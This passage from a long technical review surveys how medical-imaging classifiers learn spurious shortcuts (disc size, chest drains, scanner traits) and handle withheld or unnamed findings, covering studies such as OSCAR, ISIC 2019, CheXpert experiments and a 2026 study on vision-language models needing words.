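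Sourget and colleagues then changed the size of the mask in one class at a time. When they slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0 and stayed there as they enlarged the area further. The model had been using a larger visible disc as a cue for glaucoma.

The original masks could not expose this because an image of the disc alone preserves both the valid sign, which is the size of the cup relative to the disc, and the shortcut, which is the size of the disc. Masking can show which region a model uses, but not which property of that region. Cutting along the outline also leaves a hole the size of the disc, which may be why those images gave a slightly better AUC than images with a rectangle removed. The resizing test altered the black surround in images for models trained on masked photographs, so it doesn't establish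 that a model trained on full photographs uses disc size to the same extent. If one does, it could perform worse in populations whose discs are typically larger or smaller than those in the training data.

### Predicting diet from a knee

Another way to remove the disease is to choose a label with no known sign in the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients consumed refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that ResNet18, a small standard network, reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. When the team removed the influence of known variables such as the X-ray machine's manufacturer or the site, the models still picked up other patterns. The models could also predict the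 year an X-ray was taken.

No feature of a knee shows whether a person eats beans, so the networks must have used something associated with diet. Some of this could be information about the patients, such as age and sex, which may affect both what people eat and how their knees look. The experiment therefore does not separate information about the patient from information about the scanner. Hill and colleagues also caution that a network that can detect a variable does not necessarily use it when trained for another task.

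Even so, their result matters for medical research, because a similar AUC for a plausible target could be mistaken for the discovery of a new sign of disease. Saliency maps, which highlight the image regions with the most influence on a model's output, would not necessarily correct the mistake. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI, notes that the bean predictions came with spurious saliency maps. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of 173 papers, found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

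### Locating a shortcut in the image

Saliency maps can be more informative when researchers compare several models over a whole test set. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In their CheXpert experiment, they examined a pleural effusion detector trained on data in which 99.5% of the images with an effusion came from women. They compared it with a detector trained on equal numbers of men and women with and without the disease, and with a model trained to predict sex.

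For each model and test image, OSCAR produces a saliency map, divides it into regions and ranks them by influence. It then takes the median rank of each region across the test set. Two effusion detectors will naturally use some of the same regions, so OSCAR uses linear regression to remove the part of the suspect detector's and sex predictor's rankings that the balanced detector's ranking can predict. The main result is the correlation between what remains of the two rankings. A high correlation means that the suspect detector gives extra weight to the same regions as the sex predictor.

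The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added training patients who did not fit the planted link between sex and effusion, so the measure tracked the strength of that link. In a similar experiment with brain scans labelled for Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

Locating the shortcut did not always make it easy to remove. In photographs of faces, where the task was to detect blond hair and the misleading cue was gender, the regions linked to the cue were mostly in the lower face. Reducing their influence raised one network's accuracy in its worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. In the chest X-rays, the linked regions were spread widely, perhaps partly because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. Reducing their influence raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered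 it from 35% to 33% in the other.

To use OSCAR, researchers must suspect a particular cue, label each image for it, and have enough counterexamples to train the balanced detector, but they don't need to know which pixels show the cue. Because OSCAR compares regions, it would also work poorly in a case like the optic disc, where the shortcut and the real sign overlap.

### Looking for a shortcut in embeddings

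A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it produces an answer. Researchers can search embeddings for an unwanted attribute even if it has no clear location in the image. ShortKit-ML, the toolkit that Cajas and colleagues developed, looks for cases where

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

meaning that among patients with the same label Y, the embedding E still contains information about an attribute A, such as sex. The toolkit combines more than 20 detection methods, because each is sensitive to different patterns in the numbers.

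Cajas and colleagues tested twelve of the methods on two groups of artificial embeddings, with some of the values shifted in one group relative to the other. Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shift. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but this rule would also miss a small shift of 0.2 standard deviations, for which only five methods raised an alarm.

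Cajas and colleagues then applied 13 methods to CheXpert embeddings from seven networks. Six to eight methods detected sex, or three to five out of ten after excluding the three unreliable ones. On embeddings from MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection from another institution, two or three of those ten detected it. Simple linear probes detected sex but not race, although other methods detected both, so an audit that used only such probes could have missed race. Within every network, each method gave the same result for age as for race. Cajas and colleagues think the yes-or-no thresholds hid real differences between the two.

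Finding an attribute in an embedding does not prove that the classifier uses it. Achara and colleagues recovered sex from the internal features of their skewed effusion detector with an AUC of 0.92 and from those of the balanced detector with an AUC of 0.91, yet the balanced detector was much more accurate in its worst-performing group. Sourget and colleagues found that comparing whole embeddings can also mislead. Embeddings of full eye photographs were much closer to those of photographs without the disc than to those of the disc alone, possibly just because the first two share more pixels. Both the toolkit and the probes need labels for the attribute, so neither would find a cue that nobody had recorded.

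### Repairing a shortcut with known labels

Kina and Petersen tested ways to reduce shortcut learning when the misleading cue was a real chest drain, using CheXpert and a second pneumothorax dataset. CheXpert does not label drains, so they trained a drain detector on a labelled subset and kept only the images it classified confidently. They then selected training images so that drains appeared in 75% of those with pneumothorax and 25% of those without. The standard classifier had an AUC of 0.995 on test patients who fitted this pattern and 0.23 on those who did not.

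The rescaling that raised the lower figure to 0.73 changes only the scores, not the network. If the training set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, pneumothorax is present in 75% of the images with a drain and 25% of those without one, and a classifier learns to build this difference into its probabilities. The repair removes the difference with a separate adjustment for each group:

new odds = old odds × [π\* / (1 − π\*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)],

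where π is the share of positives in the patient's group and π\* is a common share for both groups. Suppose that π\* is 0.5. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.75 has odds of 3, which the formula divides by 3 to give a new probability of 0.5. A patient without a drain and with a score of 0.25 also moves to 0.5. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible curve to the validation scores in each group, weighting the cases as if the disease were equally common in both.

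The adjustment also lowered the AUC for patients who fitted the pattern from 0.995 to 0.73. This drop is expected from a successful repair, since the original score depended heavily on the drain. The test sets had only 100 images, so the figures are imprecise. With MedSigLIP, a large pretrained image model, the adjustment seems to have gone too far. The AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 for patients who broke the pattern but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 for those who fitted it.

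The adjustment normally preserves the order of the scores within each group, so it cannot improve the ranking of sick and healthy patients who all lack a drain, a limit that is not visible in these AUCs. It can still help untreated patients by raising their scores above the flagging threshold. It also requires someone, or another program, to record whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen's alternative needs drain labels only during training, when it penalises the classifier if patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores depending on whether they have a drain.

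Müller and Berens instead tried to keep the cue out of the features that predict the disease. Their network reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (z₁) and two for predicting the cue (z₂). Training minimised

L = L_cls + λD(z₁, z₂),

where L_cls is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, D measures the statistical dependence between the two pairs, and λ sets how much that dependence matters. They compared several versions of D, including distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. They also tried rebalancing, which simply repeats images with rare combinations of disease and cue during training.

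| Training method | AUC for effusion, link with sex reversed | AUC for drusen, link with filter reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.98 |

For effusion, rebalancing accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between training runs. The additional penalty did reduce the information about sex in the features. A simple classifier could infer sex from the effusion features with 85% accuracy after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% with the penalty added, where 50% is chance. Using an estimate of mutual information, another measure of dependence, gave an AUC of 0.85 without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the combined method.

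All these methods need a label for the cue on every training image. Müller and Berens also warn that controlling one cue does not rule out others, and that a model may switch to another shortcut when it loses the first.

### Repairing a shortcut with a small clean dataset

Boland and colleagues' method does not require labels for the cue throughout the training data. Instead, a developer selects a small set of images without the cue and trains a "teacher" network on it. A "student" network then learns from the remaining, contaminated images. Both networks have small classifiers attached to their intermediate layers, so each produces a series of provisional diagnoses as it processes an image. The student's penalty is

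L = L_CE + Σ D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where L_CE is the usual penalty for disagreeing with the labels, and D_KL measures how far the student's provisional probabilities at layer i (pᵢ) are from the teacher's (qᵢ). A student that becomes confident because of a square will disagree with a teacher that has never learned to use squares. After each pass through the data, the student's attached classifiers are retrained to keep up with its changing features.

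The intermediate layers matter because cues can affect a network at different depths. Noise made standard classifiers overconfident in the earliest layers, while squares did so mainly in later ones. Boland and colleagues tested the student on CheXpert with the cue equally common in both classes. When they matched only the final outputs, its AUCs were 0.61 to 0.68. When they also matched the intermediate layers, the AUCs were 0.69 for noise, 0.75 for fixed squares and 0.76 for varying squares, close to the control. The student also did about as well as the control on X-rays from MIMIC. On the skin images, its AUCs were 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for standard training.

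The effect of some cues can be reduced without special knowledge. CutMix, a general technique that pastes patches from one training image into another, gave an AUC of 0.76 for squares in varying positions, the same as the student. It reached only 0.53 for noise, which covers the whole image and so appears in every patch.

In the main experiments, the teacher was trained on 20% of the original training data. When it was trained on only 5%, or 56 skin images, the student still relied on the cue much less than a standard classifier did. The teacher can also be trained on images from another hospital, although one trained on about 400 MIMIC images was less helpful than one trained on about 140 from CheXpert.

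Boland and colleagues could easily find clean images, meaning those without the planted noise and squares, because they had added these cues themselves. Many pneumothorax images in public datasets also show real chest drains, and a teacher trained on such images could pass that shortcut to its student. To prevent this, someone would have to identify the images that show drains and exclude them.

Even a few mistakes in that selection may weaken the repair. Boland and colleagues deliberately left cues in some of the teacher's positive images. Squares in varying positions did little harm even when 15% of those images contained them, but noise and fixed squares noticeably reduced the student's performance at just 5%. They advise developers to focus on removing the most easily identified cues, such as treatment devices, hospital logos and other markings. Noise is easy for a network to identify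 but hard for a person to see, and they had to exaggerate it to make it visible in an illustration.

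## Experiments that withhold diseases from training

To test how a classifier handles a disease that is not among its labels, researchers choose a disease labelled in a dataset, withhold it from training, and test the classifier on patients who have it. They can remove only the label, which makes the disease an unlabelled finding, or also remove the images of patients with the disease, which makes it an unseen finding. In both cases they keep the test labels, so they know which patients have the disease.

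### Six withheld diseases on chest X-rays

Shi and colleagues tried both versions on CheXpert. They kept the labels for pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), along with a "no disease" label. They withheld six others: atelectasis, pneumothorax, fractures, lung lesions, fluid in the lungs, and pleural disease other than effusion. They trained models under four conditions and measured how well each model separated images with any disease from images with none.

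| Training images | Training labels | AUC, images with only withheld diseases | AUC, images with only the three kept diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All nine diseases and "no disease" | 0.957 | 0.962 |
| All | Only whether any disease is present | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| All | Three diseases and "no disease" | 0.957 | 0.974 |
| Only those without the six withheld diseases | Three diseases and "no disease" | 0.937 | 0.968 |

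When an image showed both a withheld disease and a kept one, every model had an AUC of at least 0.997. This is unsurprising, because the kept disease alone was enough to rule out "no disease".

Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to report a withheld disease as "no disease" when it appears alone, but their results support a weaker claim. Even the model with the lowest AUC, 0.937, usually rated an image with only withheld diseases as more abnormal than a disease-free one. They estimated by resampling that removing the images as well as the labels lowered the AUC by 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.047), so the effect is probably real but small. They do not report sensitivity at any threshold, so the share of patients with only withheld diseases whom the model would have cleared is unknown.

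Removing only the labels did no measurable harm, probably because the "no disease" label remained. Without the fracture label, a training image that shows only a fracture has zeros for consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart, just as a healthy chest does. But its "no disease" label is also zero, whereas a healthy chest has a one. To fit that label, the model has to learn to distinguish fractures from normal anatomy, even without a fracture label. The model trained without the images had no such examples to learn from. It also had fewer training images overall, but that probably matters less, since it did about as well as the others on the three kept diseases.

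This makes the experiment easier for the classifier than ordinary practice. The "no disease" label was correct for fractures only because CheXpert's schema includes fractures. The schema has no entry for air in the mediastinum, so a film that showed nothing else would normally be labeled "No Finding".

Shi and colleagues found that adding more labels, an obvious remedy, lowered performance on the kept diseases. The model trained on all the labels had an average AUC of 0.851 for those diseases, compared with 0.888 for the model trained on the same images without the six extra labels. They suggest that learning several diseases at once can make the tasks interfere with each other.

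### Recovering a withheld disease from inside the network

A model might contain information about a disease that its outputs don't show. Shi and colleagues looked for such information with representation probes. They ran the 200 studies of the CheXpert validation set through each model and recorded its final outputs, the values in its penultimate layer (the one just before the outputs) and a saliency map. They then trained a small classifier on each of these to predict whether any of the six withheld diseases was present.

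Averaged over the four models, the AUC was 0.873 from the penultimate layer, 0.860 from the final layer and 0.851 from the saliency map. The difference between the two layers was larger in the two models trained on labels for only three diseases and "no disease". For the one trained without images of the withheld diseases, one type of probe reached an AUC of 0.870 from the penultimate layer and 0.851 from the final layer. Shi and colleagues propose that the final layer discards information about withheld diseases because it doesn't help predict the training labels.

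This model's final layer may have scored highly, despite having no output for any of the six diseases, because diseases often occur together and a low "no disease" score makes a withheld disease more likely. A probe can therefore do well without any information specific to fractures or atelectasis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between diseases may affect their results and that six diseases are too few to minimise the problem. The probes also learned from labelled examples of the six diseases they were tested on, so they could not be built for a disease that nobody had labelled.

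### Training only on normal and abnormal

If a "no disease" label helps so much, a developer could train a classifier only to distinguish disease from no disease. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, did this with about 250,000 X-rays from hospitals in five Indian cities. They excluded all known cases of tuberculosis, and the images contained no COVID-19. They then tested the system on two tuberculosis datasets and two COVID-19 datasets, with laboratory tests as the reference standard.

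| Test | AUC, first dataset | AUC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| COVID-19 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The system scored lower on COVID-19 than on the other unseen disease partly because its task was to identify abnormal films, but it was scored on whether the patient had the disease. In the COVID-19 datasets, doctors had ordered the laboratory test because the patients had suggestive symptoms, and some of those who tested negative had other conditions. On review, 24.9% of the negatives in the first dataset and 31.5% in the second had other findings on their X-rays. Flagging these films as abnormal was correct but counted as an error. Nabulsi and colleagues add that many people with COVID-19 have a normal chest X-ray.

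A short calculation shows how much normal films among COVID-19 patients could lower the AUC. It uses a hypothetical detector that separates normal from abnormal films perfectly but cannot distinguish COVID-19 from any other abnormality. If every COVID-19 patient in the first dataset had an abnormal film, the detector's AUC would be 0.751 + 0.249/2, or 0.88. If 39% of them had a normal film, its AUC would be 0.68, the same as the real system's. The same share would give 0.65 in the second dataset, which also matches the real system's AUC. The real system makes mistakes, so the true share of normal films was probably below 39%, but its low scores are not good evidence that it failed to flag films on which COVID-19 was visible.

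The radiologists' results also suggest that the films contained little information about COVID-19. In the second dataset, 48% of all patients had the disease, as did 38% of those whose films a radiologist called normal. With its threshold set for high sensitivity, the system classified only about a tenth of the films as normal, and 44% of those patients had COVID-19.

Tuberculosis was an easier test, partly because its signs can resemble those of other lung diseases, so the training set probably contained many similar abnormalities. It was also easier because the scores for patients with and without the disease barely overlapped. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a normal-versus-abnormal system can flag a new disease when it resembles abnormalities in the training set.

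Nabulsi and colleagues also put some abnormal films in a group called "Other", either because the abnormality was not on their list or because radiologists agreed that something was there but disagreed about what it was. The system did better than the comparison radiologists on this group. The group mixes the disputed cases with ones that have a clear name, such as a mass near the root of the lung, so the result doesn't establish how the system did on either kind. It does suggest that a system can flag a film as abnormal when experts cannot agree on a description, as long as it doesn't have to describe the abnormality.

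### A hidden class of skin lesions

A withheld disease tends to cause a different kind of error in a forced-choice classifier. The 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) gave entrants 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in eight classes, three of them cancers. Entrants knew that the test would include a ninth class of lesions absent from the training set. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the 129 algorithms that used only the images in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. The hidden class consisted mainly of scars and benign inflammatory conditions such as eczema and psoriasis. It made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

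The 25 best algorithms correctly identified an average of 11% of the hidden class, the same as random guessing among nine classes. The top algorithm identified 1.6%. Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to classify a sample of the test images, with "not trained" as one of the options. The dermatologists correctly identified about 26% of the hidden class, and the algorithms about 6%. The algorithms did better on most other classes. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the three best algorithms were right 91% of the time and the dermatologists 70%.

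The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of lesions from the withheld categories as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. The errors reflected the lesions' appearance. The algorithms classified 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, and both are often pink. They classified normal skin variants, which include dark patches, most often as melanoma (31%). Combalia and colleagues warn that relying on such a system would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

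Shi and colleagues worried about the opposite error, in which a model reports no disease in a patient who has a withheld one. The difference comes partly from the classes each model could output. The chest models could give every disease a low score and output "no disease". The skin algorithms had no class for healthy skin, and three of their eight trained classes were cancers, so picking a class at random would give a cancer 37.5% of the time.

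Some entrants tried to recognise the hidden class by letting the model reject all eight classes, and others by flagging images whose probabilities were spread widely across the classes. The best-performing team collected its own images of skin outside the eight classes, including healthy skin, warts and cysts, and trained a model on them. These images evidently did little to help the model recognise the scars and inflamed skin in the test.

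The scoring rule may also have discouraged work on detecting the hidden class. The challenge ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the nine classes. The hidden class made up a quarter of the test images but only a ninth of the score, so an algorithm that ignored it would lose at most 11 percentage points. The low figures therefore reflect entrants' priorities as well as what was possible in 2019.

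### The 2024 and 2026 chest X-ray competitions

Lin and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each describe a competition that included a test on findings without training labels. The leading teams used vision-language models for this test. In the 2024 competition, the best average precision was 0.281 over 40 labelled findings and 0.129 over five withheld ones. In the 2026 competition, it was 0.5854 over 30 labelled findings and 0.4315 over six withheld ones.

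The same team won both parts in 2026. It trained a conventional image network for the labelled findings, and for the withheld ones it used a model that matches images to written descriptions.

The averages 0.5854 and 0.4315 cover different findings on different test images, so the gap between them does not measure how much withholding a label lowers performance. Every image in the withheld test showed at least one of the six findings, and almost all showed exactly one. The task was therefore to tell the six apart, not to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The table pools the two hospitals' images, and the shares in its second column are also roughly the average precision that random scores would achieve.

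| Withheld finding | Share of test images | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 71% | 0.878 |
| Bulla (large air space in the lung) | 9% | 0.640 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 9% | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 7% | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 4% | 0.127 |
| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 1% | 0.023 |
| Mean | 17% | 0.432 |

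Scoliosis has the highest score, but a random ranking would score about 0.71. The results for bulla and goitre are more impressive, at nearly seven times the chance level. Infarction's score is close to chance in absolute terms, and it is unreliable because it is based on only three positive images.

Scores for the labelled findings vary just as much. The winning network scored only 0.129 for lung masses and 0.155 for bronchiectasis, a widening of the airways, although it had training labels for both. It scored a perfect 1.000 for hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung), for which the runner-up scored 0.013. A difference that large probably means very few test images showed the condition. A few such findings can noticeably shift an average across 30 findings.

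The scores of 0.129 and 0.432 also come from tests too different to show two years of progress on withheld diseases. Dong and colleagues describe five of their six findings as carried over from 2024, but only bulla, osteopenia and scoliosis were on the withheld list that year. Adenopathy and infarction had training labels in 2024, when the overall winner for labelled findings scored 0.103 and 0.011 on them. In 2026, without labels, the winning scores were 0.305 and 0.023. Withholding the labels cannot have made these findings easier to detect, but the test set had changed. The 2024 test had 78,946 images from an ordinary hospital collection, with labels extracted by a program, while the 2026 test had 384 images selected because they showed one of the six findings.

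The choice of images also affects the comparison between hospitals. The winner's average precision was 0.436 on images from the Spanish collection that supplied the training data and 0.514 on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), although a new hospital would normally make the task harder. However, scoliosis made up 80% of the Spanish test images and 35% of the American ones. Dong and colleagues also suspect that their selection process favoured clear, typical examples in the American set.

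A system can rank patients well and still fail to flag the right ones. At the competition's fixed threshold, the winner's average sensitivity for the six withheld findings was only 0.10. The runner-up had a lower average precision (0.311, against the winner's 0.432) but a sensitivity of 0.49. Without labelled examples, a developer has little basis for choosing a threshold. The winner's ranking was also fragile. Its average precision on the withheld findings fell to 0.360 after the organisers resized and shifted the images by 10% and added noise to some of them.

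### A withheld label still has a name

Experimenters can score a classifier on a withheld disease only if someone has labelled that disease in the test images. They therefore withhold conditions with established names, such as fractures, tuberculosis, psoriasis and scoliosis. This means the experiments test findings that doctors can name but the classifier's label set omits, and leave untested any findings that doctors can't name.

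The distinction matters most for a vision-language model, because the user has to name the finding. A user can ask about a goitre, but has no obvious phrase for a patch of lung texture that radiologists describe in different ways.

The names of the withheld diseases may also have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The three leading entries for the withheld findings in 2026 all used models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, which includes radiologists' reports. Lin and colleagues had obtained their labels for scoliosis, bulla, osteopenia, adenopathy and infarction by searching those reports, so the reports must mention all five. The 2026 rules banned training on image labels for the withheld findings but allowed models that had learned from images and text in general. In 2024, the winning team searched the reports for examples of the withheld diseases and trained on them.

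The scores from these competitions are still useful for estimating how well a model can apply a term learned from reports when it has no labelled examples, which is common for rare diseases. But they probably overestimate performance on a disease that is new to medicine, for which no reports exist.

### Detectors for unfamiliar diseases

Another approach is a novelty detector, which refers unfamiliar cases to a doctor without naming the disease. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on 14,427 cases that clinics in California and Hawaii photographed with ordinary cameras. They treated the 26 most common skin conditions as familiar and 199 rarer ones as unfamiliar. They divided the rare conditions into separate groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test, so a detector could not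 succeed by memorising particular rare conditions. It also could not rely on differences between data sources, because the common and rare cases came from the same collection.

The simplest detector flagged a case when the classifier's highest class probability was low, and it separated rare from common conditions with an AUC of 0.721. Another measured how far the case lay from the common conditions in the network's internal features, and reached 0.681. Neither used rare cases in training. Adding a single "other" class, trained on the 68 rare conditions, raised the AUC to 0.756.

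Guha Roy and colleagues reasoned that 68 different conditions have too little in common to form one class. They gave each its own class and used the total probability of those classes as the detector's score:

p(rare | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the 68 rare training conditions c.

A new rare condition may not match any of the 68 closely. But if 60 of them each receive a probability of 1%, the total is 60%, which is enough to raise suspicion. Training minimised

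L = L_fine + λL_coarse,

where L_fine penalises the wrong condition, L_coarse penalises putting a case on the wrong side of the division between common and rare, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.1, the AUC was 0.794. With λ = 1, it fell to 0.713, and accuracy on the common conditions fell from 74.0% to 50.5%, since the network was now learning mainly to separate the two groups. Combining five models gave the best AUC, 0.830.

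An AUC of 0.830 still leaves many errors. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the combined detector misclassified 61.4% of the other. In a clinic, this would mean either referring most ordinary cases to a doctor or missing most of the rare ones.

The score also depends on which diseases the experimenters withhold and how many others they make available for training. Guha Roy and colleagues varied that number.

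| Rare conditions used in training | Rare cases used in training | AUC on 65 other rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

The AUC was still rising at 68 conditions, so adding more conditions might have raised it further. Because the number of cases grew along with the number of conditions, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

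This dependence makes it hard to compare detectors across studies. Shi and colleagues' probes had a higher average AUC, 0.873, but the six diseases in the test were also in their training data. The ISIC team that collected warts and cysts had to guess what the hidden class would contain, and guessed badly. Guha Roy and colleagues' design falls between these, because the test conditions were new but came from the same clinics and the same broad group of rare skin diseases as the training examples. They point out that strictly separating training and test conditions may underestimate performance in practice, where some rare cases would have a condition included in the training data.

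Newer image models may well improve on these 2021 results. The 2026 chest X-ray competition does not show whether they do, because its entrants knew the names of the withheld findings and every test image had at least one of them. The test therefore could not measure how well a detector separates images with withheld findings from images without them.

Guha Roy and colleagues probably made the skin test easier by removing every case to which the dermatologists had assigned several conditions or more than one primary diagnosis. They did this for simplicity, but it would have removed many of the cases on which experts disagreed. The remaining rare conditions were still unfamiliar to the detector.

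## Experiments that compare things with and without a name

Experiments with withheld diseases don't show whether a model does worse on a finding that has no name. *VLMs Need Words*, a study from April 2026, compares named and unnamed things directly, though it uses photographs, drawn shapes and faces instead of medical images. Its hypothesis is that vision-language models convert what is in a picture into words and then reason with the words. If so, a model should do well on a bicycle's pedal and badly on a spot on the frame that has no common name.

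### Matching points between photographs

Each question in the main experiment shows two photographs of the same kind of object, such as two bicycles. One point in the first photograph is marked "REF", and four points in the second are labeled A to D. The model has to choose the letter at the corresponding point, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The photographs come from SPair-71k, a public collection of 18 kinds of object, with matching points already marked across objects of the same kind.

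The research team sorted these points by hand. On a bicycle, they counted the pedal, seat and handlebar as named and the joint between two frame tubes as unnamed. This gave 11,362 questions about named points and 11,792 about unnamed ones.

The team obtained an answer to each question in three ways. The model either gave a direct answer, choosing a letter immediately, or used step-by-step reasoning, writing out its thoughts before choosing. The third method, a representation probe, used the model's internal activations instead of its stated answer. It took the activations for a small square around each point and chose the lettered point whose activations were most similar to those at REF. The probe needed no training, but the team reported its accuracy at the best layer of each model, which may slightly overstate its performance.

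The table gives the results for Qwen3VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on this task and on two similar ones with shapes and faces.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
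| Faces the model could name | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Faces of invented people | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The model was more accurate on named points than on unnamed ones, by 13.5 percentage points when it answered directly and 17.4 when it reasoned step by step. The probe's accuracy differed by only 7.0 percentage points, so the activations held almost as much information about the unnamed points, but the model made less use of it. With step-by-step reasoning, the model was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the probe on named points and 13.7 percentage points less accurate on unnamed ones.

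Two examples of written reasoning from a smaller version of the model suggest why. In one, the model described REF as lying on an aircraft's nose cone and chose the option it had also placed there. In the other, about an unnamed point on a car, it described two options as "the top of the rear window" and picked the wrong one.

The 7-point difference in the probe shows that unnamed points were harder to match even without words, perhaps because people tend to name the parts that stand out. Appearance therefore probably explains some of the difference in the model's answers. The gap between probe and answer was wider for unnamed points in all three sizes of Qwen3VL and in the larger models of two other families. It was not wider in InternVL3.5-2B or Gemma-3-4B, but their direct answers were close to chance even for named points.

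### Shapes and faces

Photographs vary in ways that are hard to control, so the team repeated the test with drawings. The ten familiar shapes included squares, circles and stars. The unfamiliar ones were squiggles, which a program drew by fitting a smooth curve through random points.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, although the probe reached 86.1%. In one example, the smallest Qwen3VL model described a squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, then looked for the same feature among the options. Such a loose description can fit several squiggles or none. The two Gemma3 models, however, gained 2 to 3 points from reasoning about squiggles, compared with 19 to 20 on familiar shapes.

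For faces, the team compared computer-generated people with celebrities whom each model could identify. It made new pictures of both groups with the same image generator, so that the generator's artefacts could not give either group an advantage. The evidence here is weaker. Qwen3VL-8B's best answers fell short of the probe by almost the same amount for celebrities (7.6 points) and unknown faces (8.4 points). The difference was clearer in the smallest model in the family, which fell short by 20.1 points for celebrities and 29.7 for unknown faces.

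The drawings have their own weakness. A star and a circle look less alike than two squiggles do, so familiar shapes would be easier to match even for a system with no vocabulary. Because the probe scored perfectly on the familiar shapes, its results can't be used to measure how much easier they are.

### Finding words in the activations

The team looked for the words themselves using a method called the logit lens. To produce its next word, a language model converts the activations in its last layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to find the word that would score highest if the model stopped there.

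In Gemma3-12B, the activations for a picture of a star gave unrelated words such as "and" and "in" up to about layer 30. Over the next few layers they gave "triangle" and "pointed", and at about layer 34 they gave "star". In later layers they gave "five", presumably for the number of points. The activations for a squiggle gave "legs".

The team then measured how different the words were for the four objects in a picture. If A is the set of words for one object and B the set for another, the distance between them is

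D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all the words that the two sets do not have in common. If one object gives "star", "pointed" and "shape" and another gives "circle", "round" and "shape", they share one word out of five, and the distance is 0.8. From layer 4 onwards, the average distance was higher for familiar shapes and faces than for unfamiliar ones in both models tested.

This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if familiar shapes gave more varied words because they look more different from each other. The logit lens shows which words the activations resemble, but the model's answer may not depend on those words. Changing what the model has learned is a better test.

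### Teaching a name and teaching the task

The team next gave squiggles names and trained two small models to answer questions such as "What is this shape called?" Each question was about a single image with at most two shapes, so the models never practised matching shapes between images. The team then gave the models the original matching task.

| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
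| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "5F1FT3" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary objects, such as "brick" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names raised accuracy. Qwen3VL-2B began to generate reasoning that REF and option D were both bricks, so the answer was D. Its logit-lens distances also rose, and the sets of names ranked in the same order by distance as by accuracy.

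This is the strongest evidence that names matter, because the squiggles stayed the same while the models learned names for them. But it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the names. The probe's accuracy also rose after training, so the models had learned to represent the squiggles better as well as to name them. Some of the improvement may come from having seen the shapes before.

Models can also apply a learned name too broadly. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five models an object with a made-up name and then altered versions of the object. The models accepted the name for versions that people rejected. They also tended not to use a made-up name for an object they already had a word for.

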